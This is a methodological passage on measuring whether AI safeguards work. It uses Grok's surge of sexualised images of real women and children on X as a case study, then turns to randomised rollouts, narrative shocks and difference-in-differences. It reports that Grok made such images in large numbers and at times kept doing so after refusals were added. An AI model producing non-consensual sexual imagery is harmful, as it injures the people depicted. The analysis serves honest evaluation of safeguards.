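The dates below come mainly from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, and *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada.

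| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23–24 December | X adds an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the platform |
| 28 December | X and xAI begin investigating misuse |
| 31 December | Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 2 January | French authorities open an investigation |
| 3 January | Musk warns that people who make illegal content will face consequences |
| 8 January | @Grok stops making images for non-paying users and starts refusing prompts for sexualised images of real people |
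| 12 January | The UK regulator Ofcom opens an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation, X announces technical limits, and xAI extends the refusals to its other Grok products |

According to some accounts, the limit to paying users began on 9 January and the technical limits on 15 January. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the technical limits covered everyone on X, including subscribers. X also said it would block such images in places where they are illegal.

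According to xAI, the public @Grok account began refusing prompts on 8 January, the same day as the paywall. The Canadian regulator published this detail only in June. The public announcements showed two interventions six days apart, so an analyst would have seen the days between them as a test of the paywall alone. A study that dated the refusals from their announcement would have credited the paywall with everything the refusals achieved in those six days.

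### The share of images and the number of images

Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, according to *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, did some checks by hand, and conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

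The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, AI-assisted classification marked 12,995 of the sample (65 percent) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million images. It marked 101 as sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

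With a random sample of this size, the sampling error on the 65 percent figure is less than one percentage point either way. The figure for children is less certain and could be off by about 4,500 images in either direction. Differences in definition can explain the gap between 65 and 41 percent, which is too large to be sampling error. The campaign group counted men and children as well as women, and included people in swimwear.

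AI Forensics has the only published comparison of the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire before and after the restrictions. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that @Grok had made for 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, and used a Google model to classify them. Of these, 53 percent showed somebody in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave similar results. AI Forensics reports that the share had fallen below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January, but gives no sample size for the later figure.

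We can't calculate how many such images Grok made from a fall in the share alone. The table combines the Times' daily volumes with rounded shares from AI Forensics. The last two rows are hypothetical, because neither source gives a daily volume for the period after the restrictions.

| | Images a day | Share in minimal attire | Such images a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 35,000 | 50% | 17,500 |
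| During the surge | 490,000 | 50% | 245,000 |
| Afterwards, if volume stayed high | 490,000 | 10% | 49,000 |
| Afterwards, if volume returned to its old level | 35,000 | 10% | 3,500 |

The share drops by four-fifths in both hypothetical cases, but in one of them Grok still makes nearly three times as many such images as it did before the surge.

The last row is probably closer to the truth. Conger and colleagues report that limiting image generation to paying users significantly reduced the number of images. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of messages to @Grok in late December asked for an image. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected 2 million public Grok conversations from 19 February to 27 March and found a generated image in only 2.5 percent. Requests and finished images aren't quite the same, but the shares differ tenfold.

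Fontana and colleagues also estimated that about 3 percent of the conversations with images, 1,526 out of 50,041, contained non-consensual intimate imagery. This figure isn't comparable with AI Forensics' 53 percent, which includes images of anyone in a bikini, whether or not the person was real or had agreed to the picture. The 3 percent includes only conversations in which a human annotator confirmed that a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and that Grok had complied. The researchers say that they can't tell whether the rate rose or fell, because their data begin after the restrictions.

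### Other reasons the images may have declined

X and xAI hold the records that would separate most of the possible causes, above all a daily log of what users asked for and what Grok did about it:

sexualised images = requests × share that Grok fulfils

Refusals lower the share that Grok fulfils. If people lost interest or took fright, the number of requests would fall instead.

The craze may have faded on its own. It took off with a celebrity's joke, and such fashions often last a week or two. Daily request counts from 1 to 7 January would help test this, because a decline that began before the restrictions would probably have continued without them. It would also help to know whether harmless requests, such as those for pictures of cats in hats, declined at the same pace.

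Publicity could have increased or reduced use of Grok. Musk published or reshared at least 30 posts celebrating Grok's growth on 7 and 8 January, according to Indicator, and readers could learn what the tool did even from hostile news coverage. That coverage may also have shamed some readers out of using it. Hourly request counts around the main news stories would show the immediate response, especially if analysts separated newcomers from people who had made such images before.

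Official investigations may have frightened users. France opened its investigation ten days before Ofcom did, so an analyst could compare requests from France and Britain during that interval. The investigations probably also pushed X to act, which makes them an awkward confounder. An analyst estimating whether the refusals worked has to remove the investigations' direct effect on users, while one estimating whether regulators' pressure worked should count the refusals as part of its effect.

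X also told the Canadian regulator that it had suspended users who repeatedly broke its rules. The suspensions could have had a large effect, because a few people make many of the images. In Fontana and colleagues' data, nine of the 839 users responsible accounted for a fifth of the 1,526 confirmed cases. The dates of the suspensions and each suspended account's earlier output would show how much of the decline came from removing the heaviest users.

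The effect of the national blocks is easier to assess. Bouchaud lists the six most common languages of the requests as English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Turkish and Japanese. Neither Malay nor Indonesian is among them, so the blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia probably explain little of the decline. Image counts by country would settle the question.

The paywall changed who was using the tool, and this alone could account for the entire fall in the share. Before it, verified users made 22 percent of Grok's images, and afterwards they made virtually all of them. Write p for the share of verified users' images that showed minimal attire in December, and q for the share among everyone else's:

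0.22p + 0.78q = 0.53

If p was 10 percent, q was 65 percent. The paywall would then have lowered the overall share to 10 percent by removing the people who made most of these images, even if Grok refused no requests. If p and q were both 53 percent, the paywall would have reduced the number of images but left the share unchanged, and the fall in the share would need another explanation, most likely the refusals. Splitting the December sample by whether the requester was verified would be enough to show which case is closer to the truth.

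### What Grok still produced

The refusals had gaps from the start. Conger and colleagues found that the public account largely ignored requests for bikinis after mid-January but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Desmarais, in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Those conversations show that people could still make such images, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of requests that Grok refused. When Desmarais's outlet, Euronews, asked for a sexual image on 20 January, Grok refused.

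After X announced its new limits, nine Reuters journalists tested Grok with their own prompts. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that Grok sometimes produced such images even when the journalists told it that the person had not consented. Fontana and colleagues then found confirmed cases throughout the five weeks they studied.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* summarises a WIRED investigation that found dozens of sexualised images and videos on Grok's website. This is good evidence that the safeguards were incomplete, but incomplete safeguards can still prevent a lot of harm. Researchers who spoke to WIRED thought the filters had reduced "undressing" images of real people, and they had noticed fewer of them on X. Users of deepfake forums were also complaining about the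 tighter moderation, which suggests that the decline was not simply due to lost interest.

X's own estimate of the effect is harder to use. In March it told the Canadian regulator that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The regulator replied that it was unclear what total X had halved, and that xAI had supplied no figures for the separate app and website. It concluded that the companies had not demonstrated that their safeguards worked. Bryant, in *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*, reports that the companies' efforts reduced incidents by 50 percent, without attributing the figure to X.

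### Did the images move elsewhere?

Images were easiest to count on the public account, which was also the first place xAI restricted. Some users may have moved to the app or the website. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had applied the same refusals to those products on 14 January, but Conger and colleagues reported that the restrictions did not extend to them.

The companies could measure this kind of displacement directly. Users can sign in to the Grok app with their X accounts, so xAI could count how many people made a sexualised image in the app after the public account had refused them. Someone would still have to judge how much harm each image did. An image saved on a man's phone does less damage than one posted in reply to the woman's own photograph, but he can still send it to her colleagues.

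The best available evidence on whether users move to other companies' tools comes from an earlier case. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for deepfake pornography, closed. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined three other forums over the following 23 weeks. It compared each forum's sections for deepfake pornography with a weighted mix of that forum's other pornography sections.

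Posting rose on other sites. One forum's deepfake section had 737 more posts a week than the comparison predicted, and 111 more newly active contributors. Another forum's section for AI-generated images gained 103 more posts, but its sections for fakes and celebrities didn't change significantly. On 4chan, an anonymous message board, the section for adult requests gained about 3,300 posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 threads from that section, 86 percent began with a request for a deepfake. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved the activity to other sites.

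Their data are better at ruling out a large fall on these forums than at proving that users moved. They acknowledge that the two events came too close together to separate their effects. Activity on the forum with the 737 extra posts began to pull ahead in mid-March, before either event and as British regulators were starting to enforce new online-safety duties. 4chan had been offline from 14 to 25 April, so its users were returning just as the House voted.

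The increase also seems too large for displacement to explain. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a count of 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes over seven years, an average of about 130 a week. One forum alone gained more than five times as many. Unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier before it closed, most of the new posts can't have moved from there. AI-generated pornography may have been growing faster than other kinds anyway, as image generators improved, in which case the comparison sections were a poor guide to what would have happened if MrDeepfakes had stayed open. Following the same people would give better evidence, for example by checking whether usernames from MrDeepfakes appeared on the other forums in May.

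### Releasing a safeguard so that its effect is visible

A company can avoid much of this confusion by how it introduces a safeguard, and randomised release is the most informative method. To separate the effects of the paywall and the refusals, X could have randomly divided its users into four equal groups: one with neither measure, one with only the paywall, one with only the refusals and one with both. News stories, investigations and boredom would have affected all four groups alike.

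Suppose the four groups made 1,000, 250, 200 and 50 sexualised images a day, in that order. The refusals would prevent 800 images a day without a paywall (1,000 − 200) but only 200 with one (250 − 50). When two measures overlap, the number of images that one prevents depends on whether the other is already in place, so even a perfect experiment can't divide the credit between them unless we specify which came first. In this example, the percentage reduction from refusals is the same with or without the paywall, at 80 percent.

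Public threads would complicate such a trial, because a user whom Grok refuses can ask a friend in another group to make the request. Assigning whole countries or communities to each group would make this less common, but would leave fewer units to compare.

The main obstacle with ChatGPT would be that serious harm is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a trial with 100 million users in each group, that would be 150,000 people per group. Suppose one in 1,000 of them would normally be hospitalized within a month, and the update prevents a fifth of those cases. The groups would then have 150 and 120 cases. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen, so even a trial of this size could easily miss a worthwhile effect. OpenAI also doesn't have its users' hospital records.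 It would have to rely on more common outcomes, such as whether people contact a helpline or, if they agree to a follow-up survey, how they are doing a week later.

In a staged release, everyone gets the safeguard, but in a random order. xAI could have extended its refusals to the Grok app in four groups of accounts, one each day from 11 to 14 January. If the refusals worked, sexualised images would have dropped in each group on its own starting date, whereas a fading craze or fear of prosecution would have reduced them in all four groups at the same time. According to xAI, the app went without the refusals until 14 January, six days after the public account got them. If the refusals had been ready for the app by 11 January, a staged release would have protected three-quarters of accounts sooner and shown whether the refusals worked.

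If random assignment is impractical, a company can at least make one change at a time. X could have started the refusals on 8 January and the paywall a few days later. A fading craze could still distort this before-and-after comparison, but staggering the changes would have kept the effects of the two measures from being confused. The company should start with the measure it expects to protect people most, so that delaying the other does as little harm as possible.

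### The ethics of withholding a safeguard

Withholding a new safeguard from some people to get a cleaner estimate can be justified, because often nobody yet knows whether the safeguard protects anyone. The pharmacist's helpline described earlier could have made things worse by leading people to guess at a dose. If clinicians disagree about whether a new style of answer helps people in crisis, giving it to a random half of those people doesn't knowingly deprive the rest of anything. Both groups can keep every existing safeguard, and an independent committee can stop the trial as soon as one group is clearly doing worse. When a company can't serve everyone at once, perhaps because a helpline is short of staff, a lottery is also a fair way to decide who goes first.

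The objection is much stronger in the Grok case, where X would have been wrong to withhold the restrictions from some users as an experiment. Exempting 1 percent of users for a single day at the height of the surge would probably have given a clear answer. But if the restrictions cut the share of pictures showing people in minimal attire from half to a tenth, it would also have put roughly 2,000 more such pictures online. Many would have shown real women who had never agreed to take part. Participants in a medical trial can weigh the risks to themselves, but here the participants would have been the users, and the harm would have fallen on other people.

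X could have learned most of what it needed without randomising which users were refused. To see whether a filter catches abusive requests, a company can run it on last month's requests and count how many it would have refused. This doesn't show whether people rephrase the request, give up or go to another tool after a refusal. To study that, X could refuse abusive requests from everyone and randomise something less dangerous, such as whether the refusal message mentions criminal penalties.

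A company can also withhold the product instead of the safeguard. The Canadian regulator recommended that X and xAI suspend Grok's image generator until they could show that their safeguards were sufficient, and the companies declined. If they had agreed, they could have first restored the generator, with safeguards on, to a random tenth of users. Comparing those users with everyone else, who would still have had no access to it, would have measured how much harm the generator caused even with safeguards, without anyone using an unprotected version.

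## Using the documented reasons for a policy change

Suppose the charity that runs the pharmacist's helpline goes bankrupt, and the chatbot company loses its safeguard for six weeks until it finds a replacement. The bankruptcy is unrelated to how many people were taking wrong doses. If poisonings rise during those six weeks and fall afterwards, the missing safeguard is a likely cause.

Economists search archives for similar cases, called narrative shocks, in which policy changed for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In *Does Monetary Policy Matter?* (1989), Christina and David Romer searched the Federal Reserve's records and found six occasions after the Second World War when the Fed tightened policy to bring inflation down. Unemployment then rose by two percentage points on average. They have since applied the method to taxes and redone the original study with fuller records.

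### From documents to a list of shocks

The researcher first collects records written at the time, because people who know how a decision turned out may describe it differently. For the newer study, *Does Monetary Policy Matter?*, Romer and Romer (2023) used the minutes and transcripts of the Fed's policy meetings from 1946 to 2016, roughly 50 to 100 pages per meeting. They read everything from beginning to end, because anyone who reads more carefully around known recessions will tend to find more shocks there.

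The next step is to classify the motive for each change using a written rule. Romer and Romer counted a tightening only if policymakers thought the economy was near its normal level, judged the existing inflation rate too high, acted to lower it, and accepted that output and employment might fall as a result. This rule excludes the small moves the Fed made for much of 1987 and 1988 to stop inflation from rising, because they were meant to offset other forces in the economy. It includes December 1988, when policymakers wanted inflation to come down and were willing to risk a weaker economy. The rule produced nine tightenings and one loosening in 70 years.

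*The Macroeconomic Effects of Tax Changes* (Romer and Romer, 2010) uses presidential speeches, congressional reports and similar documents to sort US tax changes from 1945 to 2007 by the main reason for each.

| Main reason for the tax change | Example | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| To accompany a change in government spending | Payroll tax rise for Medicare, 1965 | No |
| To counter a recession or a boom | Ford's tax cut, 1975 | No |
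| To reduce a deficit inherited from the past | Clinton's tax rise, 1993 | Yes |
| To pursue a long-run goal, such as faster growth or fairness | Kennedy-Johnson tax cut, 1964 | Yes |

The 1964 tax cut can be used to estimate how tax cuts affect output because the economy was growing steadily and the White House said it was aiming at long-term growth. Tax cuts made to fight a recession have to be excluded, since the recession also lowers output.

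Some laws are passed for more than one reason. George W. Bush proposed a large tax cut during the 2000 campaign, when the economy was growing normally, but by the time Congress passed it in June 2001, a recession seemed likely and lawmakers had added an immediate rebate. Romer and Romer discarded the cuts that took effect in 2001 and kept those from 2002 onwards.

### Tracing what happened next

With the list of shocks in hand, the researcher measures how the outcome behaved after each one. Romer and Romer (2023) use a method called local projections, which the economist Òscar Jordà introduced in 2005:

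Yₜ₊ₕ = αₕ + βₕSₜ + Σ φₖₕSₜ₋ₖ + Σ θₖₕYₜ₋ₖ + eₜₕ

where each sum runs over the previous twelve months, from k = 1 to 12.

- Yₜ₊ₕ is the outcome h months after month t, for example the unemployment rate two years later.
- Sₜ is 1 if the Fed tightened in month t by the rule above, −1 if it loosened, and 0 otherwise.
- βₕ is the estimate that the researcher wants: how much higher the outcome is h months after a tightening than it would otherwise have been.
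- The φ terms allow for shocks in earlier months, which may still be having an effect.
- The θ terms allow for the recent path of the outcome, so that the shock doesn't get the credit for a rise already under way.
- αₕ is a constant, and eₜₕ is everything else that affected the outcome.

The researcher runs a separate regression for each value of h from 0 to 60 months and plots the β's as a curve. Without the φ and θ terms, and with tightenings only, βₕ would be the difference between two averages. If unemployment averaged 7 percent two years after a tightening and 5.5 percent two years after any other month, β₂₄ would be 1.5 percentage points.

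In the actual data, unemployment peaked at 1.6 points above its expected path after 27 months, and output was 4.4 percent below its expected path after nine quarters. These are causal effects only if Sₜ is unrelated to eₜₕ. The regression can't establish this, so the argument depends on the documents and the coding rule.

### How much the coding changes the answer

Using only the 54 quarterly tax changes that passed the rule, Romer and Romer estimate that a tax rise worth 1 percent of GDP lowers GDP by 3.08 percent after ten quarters. When they ignore motives and use all legislated tax changes, the largest estimated fall is only 1.43 percent. Many of the tax rises that failed the rule paid for extra spending, which raised output while the taxes lowered it.

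Most of this difference comes from a few early years. In a related model that also lets taxes respond to past output, the two estimates are 2.93 and 1.86 percent. Starting the data in 1955, which leaves out the Korean War, changes them to 2.63 and 2.36 percent and removes three-quarters of the gap. Classifying policies by motive matters most when many of them respond to the outcome, and few US tax changes did after 1975. Most AI safety policy is endogenous, so it is probably more like the early period.

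The exogenous tax changes also had different effects. Those made for long-run goals changed output by almost 3 percent, in the usual direction. Output seemed to rise after tax increases meant to reduce an old deficit, although there were too few of these increases to rule out chance. Even when the motive for a tax change is unrelated to the state of the economy, other changes that matter can accompany it. For example, deficit packages often included spending cuts, and may have reassured investors.

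### The dispute over oil

With so few episodes, something else may have happened at the same times. Hoover and Perez (1994) argued in *Post hoc ergo propter once more* that nobody could tell whether the Fed or a jump in oil prices had caused the recessions. The dates listed by Nakamura and Steinsson support this worry. By 1994, Romer and Romer had identified seven monetary shocks, each within nine months of an oil shock. The two shocks were a month apart in 1979, and both fell in December 1988.

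Romer and Romer replied with more evidence that monetary shocks had real effects. Hoover and Perez (1994) answered in *Money May Matter, but How Could You Know* that they had never denied that monetary policy mattered. They objected that the method couldn't show it, and they thought the new evidence was of the same type as the old.

As a partial check, Romer and Romer's 2023 study reports estimates that leave out each of the ten shocks in turn. The estimated peak effect on output remained large and statistically significant every time. The result therefore doesn't depend on one badly coded date, but this check wouldn't reveal a confounder that accompanied nearly all the shocks. Using the fuller records, Romer and Romer also found two tightenings that they had missed in 1989. One, in May 1981, again came soon after an oil shock. The other, in September 1958, came 19 months after the nearest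 oil shock on Nakamura and Steinsson's list. It is also the only episode in which output grew faster than a simple forecast for most of a year before falling below it. This single case is weak evidence against the view that oil made no difference.

Fair's *Does Monetary Policy Matter?* compares the narrative results with those from a structural model, which represents the economy in equations. Both approaches implied that monetary policy affects output, but the narrative approach gave larger and more persistent effects. The evidence that an effect exists is therefore stronger than the evidence about its size.

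### Judgement, prediction and announcements

Researchers who know when the recessions came may also unintentionally read the documents in a way that fits. Nakamura and Steinsson think this danger is especially serious for narrative work because it is so laborious to repeat. Romer and Romer respond by having more than one person read each document and by publishing long appendices of quotations. When they recoded the records for their 2023 paper, they kept all of their original dates except one, which they moved by a month. This is reassuring, although the same two people did the coding both times.

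Language models now make it easy to code the same records many times, which would show how often careful readers disagree. But a model's training data usually includes how well-known episodes ended, so its coding is subject to the same hindsight bias. Removing names and dates from the documents might help.

If earlier economic data can predict the shocks, the policymakers may have been responding to the economy. Leeper (1997), in *Narrative and VAR approaches to monetary policy*, raised this objection to the monetary dates. Romer and Romer replied that with so few dates, a flexible enough model will always seem to predict them. They refitted Leeper's model seven times, leaving out one date each time, and it never predicted the missing date. Their tax series passes a similar test. Past output doesn't help predict the exogenous tax changes (p = 0.78), but it does help predict legislated tax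 changes as a whole (p = 0.002).

Hoover and Perez also objected that the method can't distinguish between the Fed acting and only announcing that it intends to act. The 2023 rule requires an action as well as a stated intention. Researchers studying AI companies would need to require the same, since a company can announce a safeguard months before switching it on, or never switch it on.

### Changes that people see coming

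A policy can have effects before it starts. Fuchs-Schuendeln and Hassan (2015), in *Natural Experiments in Macroeconomics*, explain that a forward-looking household should adjust its spending when it hears about a future change in income rather than when the money arrives. The economist Valerie Ramey therefore used news sources to find out when people learned that US defence spending would change.

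Romer and Romer define a shock by its motive, so it can still be valid if everyone expected it. The researcher still has to decide which date to use. Their tax study included both the quarter when a law passed and the quarter when taxes changed. Output mostly followed the change in taxes, with a maximum fall of 3.5 percent, and news of the law had no clear effect.

That finding may not apply to AI rules. Workers can wait until their pay falls before spending less, but a company that must comply with a rule by a set date has to build and test its safeguards beforehand. Suppose a government announces a ban on deepfake apps when they cause 100 cases of abuse a month. Apps start to close, and cases fall to 75 a month by the time the ban takes effect, then to 70 afterwards. If cases would otherwise have stayed at 100, the ban prevents 30 a month. A researcher who compares the months just before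 and just after the ban takes effect will find a drop of only 5.

### Coding AI policy changes

No published study has used the narrative method to estimate the effect of an AI safety intervention. The tests by Abraham and colleagues, described earlier, started from a list of events, but the list included reactions to accidents along with planned changes.

Under a simple rule for AI, a change would count as endogenous if the records include any mention of recent harm, expected harm or something that affects harm, such as the release of a more capable model. It would count as exogenous if the records contain some other reason and nothing suggests that harm influenced the decision or its timing.

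| Policy change | Main reason | Code | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise suspends its driverless cars, October 2023 | A car dragged a pedestrian | Endogenous | The accident also changed publicity and regulation |
| X restricts Grok's images, January 2026 | A surge in sexualised pictures | Endogenous | Demand may have been fading anyway |
| A law takes effect on a date set two years earlier | The legislative calendar | Exogenous timing | Companies prepare in advance |
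| EU ban on nudification apps, December 2026 | Harm from fake nude images | Endogenous | Companies had months of notice |
| EU delay to duties for high-risk AI, July 2026 | Late technical standards | Mostly exogenous | The duties had not yet started |
| Helpline closes (hypothetical) | The charity goes bankrupt | Exogenous | A single episode |

A company that pauses a product after an accident is reacting to harm, so the pause is a poor shock however clearly the company explains it. The start date of a law is better. Lawmakers may have passed the law because of harm, but if they fixed the date two years ahead, they couldn't have chosen it to follow a bad month. But many laws take effect on 1 January, when other laws, budgets and people's habits also change, which makes the law's effect harder to isolate.

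The best changes to study may be those made for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose a judge orders a company to take its image generator offline because of a copyright dispute. The order also stops people from making deepfakes with it, though deepfakes played no part in the decision. A researcher could then measure how much abuse disappeared and how much moved to other tools. This would estimate the effect of removing the generator, which might be much larger than the effect of a filter. A software fault that disables a filter for a weekend would be closer to the question most companies face, which is how much a filter helps.

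### Two European candidates

The EU's ban on nudification apps, which use AI to create fake nude pictures of real people, began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It has a precise start date, but it fails the test of motive because lawmakers adopted it to stop a harm that was already happening, in the same year that large numbers of sexualised pictures made with Grok appeared on X.

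App makers also had at least 128 days' notice of the start date, because the ban is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that was negotiated in public and has been in force since 27 July. Some may have left the European market early, which would make the ban look less effective in a before-and-after comparison, while others may have pushed subscription sales before the deadline, which would make it look more effective. EU countries also have until June 2027 to make sharing such images a crime under a separate directive on violence against women, so national laws may change in the same months.

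The Digital Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards companies needed for compliance were late. This delay is the better candidate on motive because the main reason for it had little to do with the current level of harm, although lawmakers might have refused it if high-risk systems had been causing a visible crisis.

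Its weakness is that the amendment didn't change what companies had to do on the day it took effect. The first of these duties would have started six days later, on 2 August 2026, so companies had none of them in either July or August. For much the same reason, Romer and Romer's tax rule excludes laws that only extend an existing tax.

The delay could still have mattered if companies that were preparing to comply stopped. Any that did probably stopped when the delay began to look likely, which may have been months before July and at different times in different companies. A researcher with access to compliance budgets could look for a slowdown after November 2025. This would measure effort but not harm. Finding out whether more people suffered unfair rejections or other harm would require records of those outcomes from before and after the slowdown.

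### Too few months and too few shocks

Even with well-coded shocks, a researcher needs a long series of outcomes. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so by the end of November 2026 a study of chatbots like it could have at most 48 months of data. Suppose a researcher copies the equation above, with its twelve lags, to estimate the effect of a safeguard after one year. The lags use up the first twelve months and the one-year outcomes use up the last twelve, which leaves 24 usable observations. That is too few to give a unique estimate of the equation's 26 coefficients.

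Using fewer lags would solve that problem but not the shortage of shocks. Suppose monthly incidents typically vary by about 20 around their average for unrelated reasons. An average over five shocks would still be uncertain by about 20/√5, or 9 incidents, so an effect would have to be around 18 incidents a month to stand out clearly from chance. Researchers could find more shocks by studying many products together, as long as a safeguard means roughly the same thing in each.

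### Why company records are harder to use than central bank minutes

Fed policymakers have discussed the same few questions several times a year since 1946, and someone has always written down what they said. For much of that time they expected the detailed records to stay secret, so they had little reason to disguise their motives. AI companies have no equivalent archive. A company may change a filter dozens of times a year, each time after an unrecorded conversation between two engineers.

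Companies publish announcements, but these are short and written for customers, regulators and possible plaintiffs. Public summaries can leave out a lot. Romer and Romer found the Federal Reserve's tightening of September 1958 in the detailed minutes, but they couldn't see it in the brief public record they had used in 1989, even knowing it was there. Announcements can also suggest the wrong date, as they did for Grok's refusals.

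Misleading explanations are also more damaging in company records than in the tax study. Romer and Romer took politicians at their word, partly because the likely error wouldn't bias the estimate. A politician who wants a tax cut for ideological reasons may claim to be fighting a recession, and the researcher then discards a valid case, which only makes the estimate less precise. A company has the opposite incentive. If it tightens a filter after a wave of complaints, it may call this a planned upgrade, and the researcher then keeps a case that should have been discarded, which can bias the estimate.

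Internal emails and chat logs would be more reliable, but outsiders usually see them only when a lawsuit or an official investigation makes them public. Such cases tend to involve serious harm, so a study based on them would include many policy changes made in response to disasters and few routine ones.

Regulators could require companies to log every significant change to a safeguard, with the date it took effect and the reason for it, and to release the log after a delay. Since 1993, the Fed has published transcripts of its policy meetings after a five-year delay. Romer and Romer cite two studies of how policymakers responded to the prospect of publication, which found that their meetings changed in some ways but found no clear change in how frankly they spoke.

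## Comparing places with and without a rule

AI companies rarely publish their reasons for changing a safeguard, but laws have public dates and apply within known borders. When only some states adopt a law, researchers can use the other states to estimate how much harm would have changed without it.

Suppose several US states pass chatbot safety laws, and a researcher measures incidents per million users in the year before and the year after.

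| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with the law | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Other states | 50 | 45 | −5 |

Incidents fell by 10 per million in the states with the law. They also fell by 5 elsewhere, perhaps because the chatbots had improved, so the researcher credits the law with only the remaining 5:

(30 − 40) − (45 − 50) = −5

This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change where the intervention did not apply from the change where it did. The counterfactual rate for the regulated states is 35, their old rate of 40 minus the fall of 5 that happened elsewhere. A researcher who compared only the rates in the year after the law, 30 in the regulated states and 45 elsewhere, would have credited the law with a reduction of 15, although 10 of that gap already existed.

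Subtracting twice removes two kinds of confounder. Lasting differences between the states, such as an older population, affect both years and cancel out. So do changes that affect all states equally, such as the release of a better model. The method fails if something else changed differently in the two groups, for example if the regulated states also began teaching schoolchildren about chatbots. It therefore assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed equally without the intervention.

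"Equally" can mean by the same amount or by the same percentage. Incidents in the other states fell by 5 per million, or 10 percent. If incidents in the regulated states would also have fallen by 10 percent without the law, their counterfactual is 36 per million, and the law prevented 6 incidents per million instead of 5.

The choice matters more when the share of incidents reported is changing. Suppose that share rises from 20 to 40 percent in every state after a national news story. Reports then rise from 8 to 12 per million in the regulated states and from 10 to 18 in the others. These are increases by factors of 1.5 and 1.8, a ratio of 0.83. The true incident rates changed by factors of 0.75 and 0.9, which is also a ratio of 0.83. Comparing percentage changes therefore removes the effect of a nationwide change in reporting. It can't remove the effect of a reporting change that the law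 itself causes, such as through a new reporting duty.

### Checking the trends

Nobody can observe how the regulated states would have changed without the law, but researchers can check whether incident rates in the two groups changed by similar amounts beforehand. In an event study, they calculate the gap between the groups in every period and compare it with the gap just before the law. In the example, the regulated states had 10 fewer incidents per million before the law and 15 fewer after it. If the gap had also been 10 in each of the three previous years, parallel trends would be plausible. If it had grown from 4 to 7 to 10, it was already widening by 3 a year, so the law would explain only 2 of the 5 incidents per million by which the gap grew afterward.

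Passing this check doesn't prove the assumption. When incidents are rare, the yearly gaps vary so much that a researcher could easily miss a trend of 3 a year. Something else may also change in the same month as the law. And if legislators acted after an unusually bad year, regression to the mean could be mistaken for an effect of the law. An event study can sometimes show this as a bump in the regulated states just before the law.

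### Laws that start at different times

States seldom adopt a law on the same day. Economists call this staggered adoption, and for many years they usually analysed it with a two-way fixed-effects regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βDᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the incident rate in state i in year t, αᵢ captures the state's lasting characteristics, and λₜ captures whatever affected all states that year. Dᵢₜ is 1 if the law was in force and 0 if not, β is the estimated effect, and eᵢₜ is everything else. β equals the difference-in-differences estimate when there are two groups and two periods, but it can be badly wrong when states adopt the law at different times.

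Suppose two states would each have 50 incidents per million every year without a law. The law prevents 10 of them in its first year and 20 in its second, as enforcement improves.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (law from year 2) | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| State B (law from year 3) | 50 | 50 | 40 |

The regression estimates an effect of −5, although the law always prevented at least 10 incidents. The estimate is the average of two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, incidents fell by 10 in state A and stayed level in state B, which correctly gives −10. Between years 2 and 3, state B adopted the law, and the regression uses state A as the comparison. Incidents fell by 10 in both states, which gives zero, but they fell in state A only because its own law was becoming more effective. If incidents in state A had fallen to 10 in year 3, the second comparison would have been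 +20 and the average +5, so the law would have appeared to increase incidents even though it greatly reduced them.

Newer methods compare each adopting state only with states that haven't adopted yet. The economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, for example, estimate the effect separately for each group of adopters in each period, then average the estimates. This fixes the bias, but it requires states without the law. In the example, none are left in year 3, so a researcher can estimate only state A's first-year effect.

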